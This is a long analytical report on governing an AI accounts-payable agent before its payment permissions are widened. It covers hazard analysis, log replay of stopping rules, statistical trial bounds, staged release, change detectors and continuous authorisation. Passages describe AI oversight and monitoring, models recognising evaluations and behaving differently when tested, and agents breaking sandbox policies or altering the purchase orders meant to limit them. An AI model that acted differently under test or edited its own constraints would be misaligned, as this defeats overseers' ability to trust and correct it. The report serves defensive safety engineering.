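Simon Mylius considers whether AI developers could spare the resources for STPA in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. He tried the method on a published description of an agent working inside an AI company. To limit the work, he took one of six losses, then one hazard, and traced four unsafe control actions to their causes. These included software bugs and organisational problems, such as staff who are responsible for a shutdown but lack the authority to insist on it. Similarly, the clerk in an accounts office may be able to stop the agent but hesitate on the last day of the month if her manager wants every invoice paid.

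Mylius argues that much of an analysis can be reused for later ones, even for other products. That would suit a permission gate, because the company would draw its control structure once and change a few arrows for each new request. Each unsafe action is linked to a hazard, and each hazard to a loss, so the team could see which entries to reopen. He has not measured how much time reuse saves. A team can also save time by focusing on one loss, though it still needs a detailed control structure.

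He expects that someone who already works in system safety could learn the method within a few weeks, but few accounts offices employ such a person. He also accepts that STPA depends on judgement, and defends this by arguing that data on the most serious AI risks are scarce. That defence is weaker for an agent that handles 2,000 invoices a month, because the company can and should count the agent's errors.

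To show how much work STPA takes, Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects in a service, and an analysis done at the outset "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". He takes these figures from a 2021 Google presentation by Falzone and Thomas. The claim about prevented incidents is a judgement made in hindsight, and Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook.

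In Google's later article, Falzone and Treynor Sloss don't repeat those figures. They write that each analysis took "engineer-weeks of work", which is compatible with the earlier account, since two engineers working half-time for five months would put in about 22 engineer-weeks. They report that the analyses together found hundreds of scenarios in some of Google's most complex systems, and that engineers fixed or reduced the problems before they led to outages. They don't estimate how many of the problems would otherwise have led to outages, or how many another method would have found.

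Smaller analyses take less time. MIT's *STPA for program management* (2025), a presentation about a programme for choosing AI training materials, reports a total of about 50 hours. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for roughly an hour a week over four months. The total is close to the 37 hours of staff time estimated for a HAZOP of the payment agent's four tools, but the systems are too different for a real comparison.

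Finding people to do the work may be harder than finding the hours. Holthaus reports that Google's first three-day workshop filled up within days, but only about half of those who registered came. Attendees enjoyed the workshops, but most never tried STPA on their own systems. Google's podcast *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* describes efforts to adapt the method to make it more practical for commercial software.

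Google's experience may also transfer imperfectly to agents. Holthaus says STPA narrows a search from millions of lines of code to a few hundred, because each scenario shows where the software makes an unsafe decision. A language model's decisions aren't written as lines of code that a team can inspect. The team can establish that the model might pay a false invoice, but it can't find and correct the code responsible, so it has to put the constraint in the tool, the ledger or a person's duties.

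### Choosing between HAZOP and STPA

Leveson and Thomas write that in many comparisons with HAZOP and other older techniques, their method, STPA, found every scenario the others found and many more, often involving software, at much lower cost. They also report that in some cases only STPA found the cause of an accident that nobody had told the analysts about. They include no figures and refer readers to presentations at MIT's own workshops for details.

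*My experience of the MIT STAMP workshop 2020*, by the software company Codethink, mentions a talk comparing STPA with HAZOP and two other methods on an industrial cooling system. It also complains that companies keep so much of the work confidential that little detail is public. The Finnish studies checked HAZOP against real incidents and counted what it missed. The handbook's claim would carry more weight with a similar count for STPA.

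HAZOP and STPA differ more in where they direct the team's attention than in which hazards they can find. A slide from INCOSE, the systems engineers' association, lists HAZOP among methods for situations that are both unreliable and unsafe, and lists STPA as also covering situations where everything works reliably and is still unsafe. That division seems too strict, because a HAZOP team with a well-written design intent can find that the agent might pay a fake invoice even though every component works.

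The tool for correcting purchase orders would probably look harmless on its own HAZOP worksheet, but STPA's control structure can reveal a problem. The tool adds an arrow from the agent to the purchase orders, and another arrow already runs from those orders to the payment tool, so the agent could alter the information that is supposed to limit it. This suggests the constraint that the payment tool must not rely on an order the agent has changed until a clerk has approved the change. STPA could also miss the problem if the team left the purchase orders off the diagram because it considered them mere data.

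HAZOP is better than STPA at making a team examine individual values. An STPA team should also consider whether an action is excessive, insufficient or in the wrong direction, but a team using a HAZOP worksheet goes through the payee, the amount and the timing one by one.

| Permission change | Method to start with | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Approval removed | STPA | The change removes a controller and its feedback. |
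| New tool that calculates or pays | HAZOP | Most of the danger lies in wrong values. |
| New tool that edits shared records | STPA, then HAZOP | Other safeguards may depend on those records. |
| Access to more data | STPA | The harm depends on where the data can go next. |
| Higher spending limit | The existing HAZOP rows on amounts | The control structure stays the same, but a mistake costs more. |
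| New sub-agent | STPA | The company gains a controller that somebody has to supervise. |

The payment request fits two rows of the table because it removes an approval and gives the agent a tool for making payments. The team would do best to start with STPA, because removing the clerk affects which safeguards the team can rely on in the HAZOP. The table leaves out model replacement because it adds no tool and moves no arrow in the control structure diagram. A replacement model needs new tests more than a new list of hazards.

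## What tests and logs can show before a permission is widened

A hazard review can show the head of finance that the agent might pay the wrong vendor, but not how often it would. She needs a record of the agent's work to estimate that. The company has a long record, because the agent drafts 2,000 payments a month and a clerk checks each draft. But the agent could not release payments during any of that time, and the owners now want to let it.

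### Why logs settle a tightening more easily than a widening

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, work out what a company can learn about a proposed change from logs it already has. In their main example, a second model scores each of a coding agent's commands for risk. At present every command runs whatever its score, and the owners are considering a stricter rule. To evaluate it, they take each logged episode (one recorded run of the agent) and apply both rules to the recorded scores until the rules disagree. There are three possible results:

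- **The rules never disagree.** The episode would have gone the same way under the new rule, so its logged outcome still holds.
- **The new rule stops the episode.** The log shows everything up to the stop, and the owners declare what a stop costs, for example that the task counts as failed.
- **The agent continues, but differently.** It may now reach situations that the log never recorded.

Their toy episode has four steps, with risk scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. A rule that stops the agent at any score above 0.94 would end the episode at the third step. The rule would prevent harm at the fourth step but would come too late for harm at the second, so a log that records only whether harm occurred can't show whether the rule would have prevented it.

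If the rule blocks the third step and lets the agent try again, the agent might choose something safer, give up, or find another way to do the same damage. The log can't show which it would do, because the agent had never been blocked before.

Using 300 logged episodes that recorded when harm occurred, Zhao and colleagues could certify with 95% confidence that a stopping rule would keep the harm rate to 6.4% or less. Without the timing, the lowest limit they could certify was 15.9%. More episodes logged without the timing would not have closed that gap, so a company has to decide what to log before it needs the evidence.

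Suppose the payment agent has had its new permission for a year, and the owners want to cut the limit from €500 to €300. They can predict most of the effect from the log, because payments of up to €300 would go through as before and larger ones would go to a clerk. They only have to estimate what happens after a payment reaches the clerk, and they shouldn't assume that the clerk never errs. In one of Zhao and colleagues' logs, the stopping rule halted 372 of 1,000 episodes before any harm, and the predicted harm rate was 3.9% if none of those episodes led to harm later. If a halted episode still led to harm with probability *p*, the rate would be 3.9% + 37.2% × *p*, which passes 10% once *p* exceeds about 16%.

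Stricter checks can also block legitimate work. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested automated reviewers that approve or block an agent's requests. Adding a second reviewer after the first prevented one wrong approval but blocked 171 lawful requests. An owner who replays the log invoice by invoice can see which payments a stricter rule would delay.

The present request would loosen the agent's permissions. Every logged episode ends with a draft. Under the new permission, the agent would call the payment tool and act on the result, which could be a confirmation, a refusal or no answer. The HAZOP worksheet included a case in which a late confirmation leads the model to pay twice. Even 50,000 drafts could not show how often this would happen, because the agent has never had to wait for a confirmation. Zhao and colleagues advise owners to collect logs under the most permissive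 rule that is safe, since they can replay stricter rules from those logs but not looser ones.

The existing log is still useful for finding mistakes that the agent makes before the release. Each draft names a vendor and an amount, and the clerk's corrections show how often these were wrong. The owners could also reduce the mistakes that the log would miss by having the payment tool end the agent's work on an invoice as soon as it sends the money. An ordinary program would then handle late confirmations, and the agent could not retry the payment.

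### Rerunning only what the log leaves open

Owners can fill the remaining gap in the evidence in three ways. They can look for matching cases, such as records from another office where the same agent already releases payments. They can restore a saved copy of the system from the point where the old and new rules diverge and let the agent continue from there. Or they can calculate bounds by assuming the best and then the worst about everything unknown.

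Zhao and colleagues compared bounds with reruns on 7,200 logged episodes, but they did not test matching cases. The agent worked at a command line in a sandbox (an isolated test system). "Harm" meant breaking a declared policy, for example by using the network or changing files outside the agent's own folders. They considered two rules that refused risky commands and allowed up to two retries. The lenient rule refused at least one command in 14% of episodes, and the strict rule did so in 41%. They would approve a rule only if they could show, with 95% confidence for each, a harm rate of at most 25% and a task success rate of at least 37%.

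| | Lenient retry rule | Strict retry rule |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate, from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Harm rate, after reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm rate, in live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision after reruns | Refuse | Approve |
| Decision after live runs | Refuse | Approve |

The researchers could not decide on either rule from the log, because both ranges include 25%. They had saved the sandbox before every risky command, so they could rerun just the 3,961 parts that followed a refusal. These reruns led to the correct decision on both rules with half the agent calls of a live test.

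That saving depends on how the comparison was made. Zhao and colleagues chose the size of the live test afterwards, so that it would reach both decisions in at least 90% of random samples. They also assumed the log already existed and didn't count the calls used to collect it. With those calls included, the log and reruns together needed about twice as many calls as the live test. The accounts office has its log, but it probably has no saved states, which took up 441 GB in the experiment.

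Treating each refusal as the end of the episode can underestimate harm. This assumption put the lenient rule's harm rate at 24.5%, under the ceiling, but the live rate was 28.8%. An accounts office would make the same mistake if it assumed that the agent gives up whenever the payment tool refuses a payment.

The method's two main assumptions are that only the rule changes, while the model, the tools and the people who use them stay the same, and that the agent does not anticipate the change. Zhao and colleagues tested the second assumption by telling the agent in its instructions about a stopping rule. The rule then stopped 181 of 400 episodes, compared with 153 when the agent was not told. The harm rate was the same, but replaying the log would have given the wrong number of stops. The owners should therefore test the payment agent with the exact instructions it will have, including any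 sentence that tells it nobody will check its payments.

Reruns also need an accurate copy of the agent's surroundings. The sandbox checks compared only files, whereas the payment agent's surroundings include a bank, several clerks and a few hundred vendors. In all four rerun comparisons, the live harm rate was 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points higher than predicted. These gaps were within the margins set beforehand, but since all four predictions were too low, a predicted rate just under the limit deserves some suspicion.

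Individual requests are easier to rerun than whole episodes. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) records one request an agent made after encountering hostile material, then replays it under different permission policies, restoring the system each time. The office could do this with a draft based on a fake invoice and see whether the payment goes through under the old permission, the new one, or both. The study also checks the format of each request so that a malformed one isn't mistaken for a refusal, and the pre-start check needs the same precaution.

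### How many clean payments are enough

Suppose the agent handles 300 payments under supervision and gets none wrong. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%. A higher error rate would make it even less likely, so the owners can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. After *n* trials without an error, the upper bound is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Drug regulators use this approximation, called the rule of three, when a side effect has not appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

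At an error rate of 1%, paying all 2,000 invoices unchecked would produce 20 wrong payments a month, and paying only the 900 that the request covers would produce nine. At their average value of €178, those nine would total about €1,600 a month before the company recovered anything. The owners should ask whether they could accept that loss. They shouldn't expect it, because 300 clean trials are just as compatible with an error rate near zero.

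Showing an error rate below 0.1%, or less than one wrong payment a month at 900 qualifying drafts a month, takes about 3,000 trials without an error. That is more than three months of supervision. A single error raises the number of trials needed to about 4,700.

The owners must also fix the number of trials in advance. If they continue until they see 300 clean payments in a row, an agent that gets 1% wrong will produce such a run after about 1,940 payments on average, which is little more than two months' work. They may start a new count after making a repair, but an error that led to no repair stays in the total.

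These calculations assume that the trials are independent, so that one result doesn't help predict the next. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, call this assumption approximate at best for a driverless car, whose successive decisions are often linked. Invoices are linked too: if the 300 come from 30 vendors, and the agent either can read a vendor's layout or can't, the company has closer to 30 trials and a bound near 10%.

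Zhao and colleagues measured how strongly two agents' failures can be linked when they work in turn on the same task. The first agent broke the policy in 16.9% of runs and the second in 11.5%. If their failures were independent, both would have broken it in about 2% of runs, but both did so in 8.5%.

Running the same 300 invoices five times shows whether the agent is consistent, though it doesn't produce 1,500 independent trials. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency by averaging (2*p* − 1)² across tasks, where *p* is the agent's success rate on each task. An agent that gets each invoice right 90% of the time scores 0.64, while one that always gets the same 90% of invoices right and always fails on the rest scores 1, although their average accuracy is the same. The owners would much prefer the consistent agent, because they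 can find the kind of invoice it gets wrong and send those to a clerk.

A bound for all invoices may not hold for each kind. If only 30 of the 300 were in a foreign currency, the bound for those is 10%. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare but severe failures. A payment to a fraudster should likewise be reported separately from a payment that went out a day late.

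### When a change resets the count

A clean trial applies only to the combination of model, instructions and tools that was tested. When Zhao and colleagues reran the inputs from 99 logged episodes, the original model reproduced all 99 exactly and a newer model reproduced none. Even the original model reproduced only one or two after a change in numerical precision or in the low-level software that ran it. Exact matching is a strict test, since a new model could word its notes differently and still pay the right vendor. But after such changes, reviewers can no longer determine from the old log what the agent will do.

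Old trials can still count as evidence after a change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a driverless car with a clean record in winter that will now drive in summer. They start from an assessor who is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. In their example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. But their car is the same in both seasons, and they leave software updates to future work. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) considers a new version and finds that the old record counts in full only if the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse.

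Owners can rarely be certain that a new language model is at least as reliable as the one it replaces. A higher test score doesn't establish this, because Rabanser and colleagues found, across 15 models and two benchmarks, that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. The count of trials should therefore return to zero when the model changes, and usually when the agent's instructions do. Moving the payment tool to an equivalent server needn't reset the count. Each trial's record should include the model version, because a supplier may update a model without changing its name.

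### From tests to shadow mode

The owners could run their trials in a test environment, where mistakes do no real harm. However, some models can detect that they are being tested and may then behave differently. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for this ability, notes that this can skew test results in either direction, since a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

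Researchers disagree about how much it matters if a model recognises that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. It also cites an experiment in which models that said they were in a test behaved much as usual. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure.

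The company can reduce the problem by using real invoices in shadow mode, where the agent proposes an action and a person decides what to do. The accounts office already works almost this way, but the clerk sees the agent's draft before she decides, and she may stop looking closely once most drafts are right. It would be better if she decided on some invoices before seeing the drafts, and a program then compared her answers with them.

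Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, warn that a low correction rate can mean either a competent agent or an inattentive reviewer, and suggest occasionally planting errors. Suppose the office plants 40 wrong drafts, all blocked from payment, and the clerk catches 30. If she catches real errors at the same rate, finding none in 300 drafts supports an upper bound on the agent's error rate of about 1.3%, rather than the 1% that would apply if she caught every error.

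Shadow mode can't show what would have happened without the person. Salako and Muhammad point out that a safe outcome after a car brakes doesn't prove that the car needed to brake. Likewise, when the clerk sends back a draft, the company doesn't learn whether the payment tool would have refused it. Salako and Muhammad's main finding is that even a cautious analysis can dangerously overstate software's reliability if the logs record only that it failed, and not how. The clerk should therefore note whether a draft had the wrong vendor, amount or date.

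### A limited live release

Only live use shows how the agent handles real confirmations, how vendors react, and whether anyone still reads the evening log. The planned limited start allows about 320 payments of up to €100 each. If the error rate were 1%, about three would be wrong, costing at most about €300. At the same rate, a year at the full limit would bring 10,800 payments and 108 errors. The 300 clean trials can therefore justify the limited start without justifying the full permission.

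Aviation uses a similar argument. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that a new airliner might make 1,000 test flights, while the Airbus A320 family had already flown more than 62 million times. No test programme could support a claim about that many flights, so the regulator needs confidence in the first six months, when only a few aircraft are flying. Their record then supports confidence in the next six months, when the fleet is larger.

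Small payments may not resemble large ones. If most invoices under €100 are for phone bills and stationery, 320 clean payments are weak evidence of how the agent would handle a €450 repair bill. The owners could raise the limit to €250 first, or have a clerk keep checking the first 100 payments above €100.

Reviewers should also count near misses, such as payments the tool refused because the vendor was wrong. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that if near misses are much more common than losses, a developer who finds and corrects their causes can gain confidence faster than losses occur. It adds that developers must already expect the car to be safe enough before a pilot begins. The same condition should apply to an agent before a limited release.

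### Criteria for widening and withdrawal

Several recent designs give agents more freedom in stages, and most make that freedom easier to lose than to gain. Weber and Taneja require a low and falling correction rate and a person's approval before an agent moves up a stage, but they move it down automatically. In *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, any team member can demote an agent without formal approval. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), which concerns agents that repair computer networks, returns the whole system to giving advice if failures suddenly increase. Shajari suggests adding a waiting period to stop an agent from moving up and down repeatedly, and keeping the history where the agent can't alter it.

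There is little evidence that the thresholds in these proposals work. Weber and Taneja's pilot tested the quality of answers on 40 to 60 prompts at a time, not the promotion rules. An agent that needed no corrections from the start could never qualify for promotion under a literal reading of their formula, because its correction rate couldn't fall. *HAIF* recommends between three and eight work cycles before each promotion. If a cycle contained ten tasks, eight cycles without a failure would still leave an upper bound of nearly 4% on the failure rate.

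The accounts office can do better by choosing its numbers from the arithmetic and writing them down before the first trial:

| Stage | What the agent does | Move on when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | It drafts payments, and a clerk decides. | 600 qualifying drafts contain no wrong vendor or amount, and clerks catch 90% of planted errors. | The agent stays here until it meets the criteria. |
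| Limited release | It releases up to €100 per payment and €1,500 a day. | After 20 working days and at least 300 payments, none has gone to the wrong vendor or gone out twice. | One payment goes to the wrong vendor or goes out twice, or the model changes. |
| Full permission | It releases up to €500 per payment and €10,000 a day. | The head of finance renews the permission after 90 days. | Any event that would end the limited release occurs, or clerks find a serious error in their sample. |

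The last row depends on how many payments the clerks still check. Checking one in twenty would cover 45 a month, or 135 before the first renewal. If all 135 were correct, the upper bound would be 2.2%, so the company would be renewing the permission on weaker evidence than it required to grant it. Checking one in nine would cover 300 in 90 days and, if all were correct, bring the bound back to 1%. At three minutes each, these checks would take five of the 45 hours a month that the permission saves.

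## Whether agents change too fast for formal review

The trials planned for the payment agent would take about seven weeks. At 900 qualifying drafts a month, the office needs three weeks to collect 600 in shadow mode, and the limited release lasts another four. If the model changes, the trials start again. The most capable language model usually keeps its lead for about seven weeks too, so a company that always moved its agent to the leading model might never finish the trials.

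The objection that agents change too fast for formal review has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Agents change often, and sometimes nobody announces the change.
2. A formal review takes longer than the time between changes.
3. A cheaper review would lose what makes a review worth having.
4. People will therefore skip the review, or sign it without reading.

In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) present much of this case as it applies to financial institutions. These institutions update their model inventories periodically, but an agent's tools, connections and reasoning can all change between reviews. Narayanan and Nagaraj conclude that software should do more of the reviewing, but someone else could use the same premises to argue for no review at all.

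### How often an agent changes

The seven-week figure comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of what language models can do. Epoch AI, which compiles the index, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 led for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since. The lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and models have held it for a median of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

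Developers are racing each other to release new models, but their customers don't have to adopt every one. A refinery doesn't buy a new pump every time a manufacturer brings out a better one. If the accounts office changed its model once a year, the agent would spend seven weeks of that year on trial. The office could cut that to four weeks by letting the old model keep its permission while the new one drafts the same invoices in the background. A clerk would check the invoices where the two drafts differ, plus a sample of the rest in case both models made the same mistake.

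An agent can change without the company deciding to change it. Iyer (2026), in *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, describes how an agent's risks can shift between deployments. The provider may update the model, a supplier's tool may stop matching its description, or a long-running agent may accumulate memory that alters what it does. Ordinary change control depends on somebody reporting a change, and in these cases there may be nobody to report it. As evidence, Iyer cites a 2023 study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, which measured how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had changed between March and June of that year without any public account of the updates.

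Iyer then scores how well three kinds of team could handle failure scenarios, with up to two points each for detecting, containing and escalating the failure. The median score was 4.5 out of 6 for conventional software teams, 4 for mixed teams and 3 for teams that build agents. Five of the agent teams' 15 scenarios scored 2 or less, and none of the other teams' scenarios did.

Iyer makes clear that the evaluation is synthetic. Iyer described what each kind of team has available, and a program derived the scores from those descriptions. Three real managers were involved, but they only judged whether the categories looked familiar. The low scores also depend on the premise that agent teams have no named owner for their tools' contracts, for chains of actions, or for the boundary with other departments. When Iyer gave the imaginary agent team those three owners and changed nothing else, all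 five low scores disappeared. If real teams resemble the imaginary one, they mostly need someone whose job is to notice changes, and appointing that person takes no longer for a fast-changing agent than for a slow one.

Model updates also need to be distinguished from permission grants. The payment agent might get a new model without anyone in the office knowing, but it can't gain the power to release payments unless somebody changes a setting. A review required before permissions are widened therefore only has to keep up with changes to those settings.

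Permissions can change quickly too, if granting one takes a single click. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code, a coding agent, had written a rule that lets it run certain commands without asking. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, and many of the rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. Each rule widened an agent's authority, presumably without a hazard review.

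A supplier can also remove an approval on its customers' behalf. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that from 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on several plans would start in "auto mode", in which an automated check, rather than the user, reviews each action. Customers could choose a different default, but those who had never chosen one had a week to consider the change.

### A queue of requests

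A large company might have one team that reviews permission requests for all its agents. If the team can handle ten a week and twelve arrive, the backlog grows by two a week. After 13 weeks, 26 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait more than two and a half weeks. After a year, the wait exceeds ten weeks. By then many owners will have stopped asking for review, as happened at plants that required a HAZOP for every change.

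Raising the team's capacity to twelve would not be enough, because requests don't arrive evenly and the team can't save unused time from a quiet week for a busy one.

If three-quarters of the requests belong to a class that the company has approved in advance, the team has three a week left to review. If requests arrive at random and reviews vary in length, the simplest queueing formula gives the average time from request to decision as 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals). Here that is 1 ÷ (10 − 3), or one-seventh of a week, about a day.

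That answer is a little optimistic, because the nine requests that left the queue were probably the easy ones. If the remaining three each take twice as long to review as the old average, the team can handle only five a week, and the average time rises to half a week. If they take three times as long, capacity falls to about 3.3 a week and the average time rises to three weeks. The company should therefore measure how many review hours its pre-approved class saves, as well as how many requests it removes from the queue.

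The second premise also combines the hazard review with the collection of evidence, which take very different amounts of time. Going through the 28 HAZOP prompts for "release payment" takes a little over two hours. Collecting evidence is the slow part. A seven-week trial delays the saving of 45 hours a month, but the office continues to pay its suppliers on time during the trial.

### Sorting changes and approving some in advance

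A review that takes less effort is less useful if the company applies it to every change. *Streamlining change approval*, from DORA, a research programme on how organisations deliver software, lists "treating all changes equally" among the common mistakes, because reviewers then can't concentrate on the changes that need attention. The points system for the payment request already sorts changes by how much review they need.

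Narayanan and Nagaraj sort agents into tiers that determine how much testing each one needs. An agent in the top tier must pass tests with planted hostile instructions and tests at the limits of every tool's parameters, and it must supply at least 500 samples of its reasoning. An agent in the lowest tier needs only a check on the spread of its outputs. Under their formula, a longer list of tools can never raise an agent's tier by itself. They consider this a strength because trivial tools can't inflate the score. It could be a weakness in a permission gate, because two modest tools may be dangerous together.

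The company can also assess changes in advance. The arrangement for medical software described earlier is called a predetermined change control plan, and the FDA issued final guidance on it in August 2025 (*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*). With such a plan, a manufacturer can update AI software after clearance or approval without a new marketing application for each change the plan covers (law firm Ballard Spahr, *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*). The plan covers the changes, the method for making them, and their likely impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*).

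For the payment agent, the planned modification could be a newer version of the same supplier's model, with the same tools, instructions and limits. The method would be the same seven-week trial. Under impact, the plan would require someone to tell the clerks if the new version marks unclear invoices differently. When the supplier releases the new version, an engineer would check that it fits the description, and the trial would begin without a meeting.

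This is a fair answer to the third premise, because the team's work on what could go wrong remains useful as long as the change stays within the description, and only the tests need repeating. But the plan doesn't shorten the tests. It would also get less independent scrutiny than a medical device plan, because a device maker submits its plan to a regulator, while the accounts office would approve its own. Someone outside the office, perhaps an auditor, could at least check that the description is narrow enough.

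### Detectors that suspend a permission

A plan can't help with a change that nobody knows about. Iyer suggests that instead of relying on a record of changes, companies build a tool to detect them, with a named owner who can freeze the agent when something has changed.

Narayanan and Nagaraj describe how an automated check for changes to an agent could work. Whenever somebody saves a change to the agent's configuration, a program scans the model's version, the list of tools, a digital fingerprint of the instructions, and the other agents that this one depends on. It also queries the model's provider at intervals to find out which version is running. If the version has changed, the agent can automatically lose its validated status, and an agent without that status can't run.

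They tested the design on a simulated inventory of 17 agents. When one agent failed its validation, the system blocked the six that depended on it, directly or indirectly, and left the other ten running. The rules guarantee that result, so the finding about false alarms is more useful. One common way of setting the alarm threshold raised a mild alarm for roughly 90% of the top-tier agents that had not drifted. Staff at a real company would soon learn to ignore such an alarm. The method compared samples of the wrong size, and setting the threshold to match the live test fixed the problem.

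A version number shows only the updates the provider chooses to disclose, so the accounts office has to test the agent to catch a silent one. It could give the agent 60 old invoices every night and compare the vendor, amount and date with the earlier results. If an update alters the outcome on 5% of such invoices, the chance that at least one of the 60 differs is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If it alters only 1%, the chance falls to about 45%, and repeating the same 60 the next night adds little, so the office should rotate the invoices. It should also record how often the unchanged agent's results vary, because a model doesn't always give the same answer twice.

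The comparison has to be made invoice by invoice, because an agent that began to overpay some vendors and underpay others would have a normal monthly total. In one of Iyer's scenarios, which scored 1 out of 6, an update widens the spread of a model's output without changing the average, and software in another department starts to fail occasionally. Neither team's monitoring detects anything unusual, and tracing the cause takes weeks.

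When the detector raises an alarm, the payment agent should return to only drafting payments. A clerk then has to resume releasing them, which takes about two hours a day. The office can rely on the detector only if it has kept someone who can spare those two hours at short notice.

### Continuous authorisation

In Shajari's continuous authorisation design, the system recalculates an agent's authority whenever the evidence behind it changes. Each version of that authority has a number, called the authority epoch, which rises only when the authority widens or narrows. Every approved action carries the number that was current when it was approved, and the system rejects any action with an old number at the last checkpoint before it takes effect.

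Shajari's example is a trading order approved under epoch 41. While the order waits in a queue, new evidence leads to a lower limit for the agent, and the epoch becomes 42. The checkpoint then blocks the order, and the agent has to request approval again under the new limit. A program that treated the queued order as already approved would send it. The accounts office could use the same check on the 30 payments that were already in the bank file when the clerk stopped the agent, as long as it ran the check when sending the file to the bank.

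Shajari tested this with a simulated broker. In one test, the agent stayed the same but the market moved into conditions that the agent's evaluation had not covered. The agent's order limit fell from $10,000 to $1,000, and it lost permission to trade live. Its authority was restored when the market returned to normal. In another test, an order approved before such a change never reached the broker. Changing a dashboard's colour theme correctly had no effect.

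People still decide how cautious the system is. Given the same evidence and the same change in the market, a more tolerant policy allowed the agent to trade live with a $5,000 limit. Somebody had to choose between those policies beforehand, and formal review is meant for decisions of that kind.

Working out the new authority took less than four microseconds, although Shajari measured this in a different configuration from the trading tests and left out networks, databases and outside services. The decision is therefore fast once the evidence exists, but collecting the 600 drafts still takes three weeks.

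The tests showed agents losing authority and then regaining it, but not earning more than they started with. They therefore support this design as a quick way to narrow authority, but provide little evidence about widening it.

The argument that agents change too fast for formal review is strongest for agents that change themselves, by rewriting their own instructions, saving new skills or adding to their memory. Shajari sets out three responses, none of them tested. The owners can restrict the agent to a sandbox, or to actions that a person approves, until they have new evidence. They can let it keep only the authority that the earlier evidence still supports. Or they can let it keep all its authority, if the earlier evidence explicitly covered that kind of learning.

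An agent that changes every day can't complete a seven-week trial, so under the first two responses it would never get a permission based on its own record. It could still get one based on limits enforced outside the agent, such as a payment tool that blocks anything above €20. The first two premises are true of an agent like this, and it is reasonable to give it less authority as a result.

### Hazard reviews drafted by a model

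Language models might reduce the work of review. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) explain that each unsafe action can have four types of loss scenario, so a small system with 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe actions and 320 scenarios. At four scenarios each, the payment agent's 28 STPA questions could lead to 112 scenarios.

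The drafts have been poor so far. Of the earlier evaluations that Raeisdanaei and colleagues review, one found that less than half of the model's STPA entries were correct, and another found that about half were. A third evaluation found the results unreliable without human intervention. At least some of this work used GPT-4, which newer models surpassed long ago. However, the low share of valid HAZOP scenarios mentioned earlier comes from a 2026 study.

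*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that addresses one cause of gaps. The tool creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, action and type of unsafe action, and the model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. This keeps the model from skipping a combination, though its answers can still be poor.

They also had the tool analyse its own design, to see whether it would arrive at the 21 principles they wanted such a tool to follow. Two leading models together recovered 18, and a weaker pair recovered 12. The test was fairly lenient, because the tool's instructions contained the principles and a program scored the answers by matching words. Tetteh and colleagues also report that an apparent jump in an earlier experiment disappeared when they repeated it under controlled conditions. A company that reviews its hazards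 with a cheap model may therefore get a much thinner analysis than published results suggest.

*From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* compares model-assisted hazard identification with the work of human experts. The model could look up safety knowledge for the field, and engineers checked its output at fixed points. On a limited manufacturing example, this took less of the experts' time than traditional workshops but produced a less complete list of hazards than experts working alone.

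Wrong scenarios in a model's draft are much easier to correct than missing hazards. Reading 112 draft scenarios at two minutes each takes less than four hours, and an experienced team can discard the wrong ones along the way, but nobody can spot a missing hazard by reading the draft. The team should therefore write its own list first and then use the model's list as it would use a second team's. This saves less time than starting from the draft, but the model's list can then only add hazards to the review.

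### Approval that adds delay without safety

There is good evidence that some formal approval achieves little. In research presented in 2019, DORA found that requiring approval from people outside the team, such as a senior manager or a change advisory board, slowed software delivery. It found no evidence that more formal external review was associated with fewer failed changes. Slow approval also led teams to release larger batches less often, which made failures more likely.

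Forsgren, Humble and Kim made a stronger claim in *Accelerate* (2018), an earlier book from the same research. In a passage quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, they write that external approval was correlated with slower delivery and recovery, had no correlation with the rate of failed changes, and was worse than having no approval process at all.

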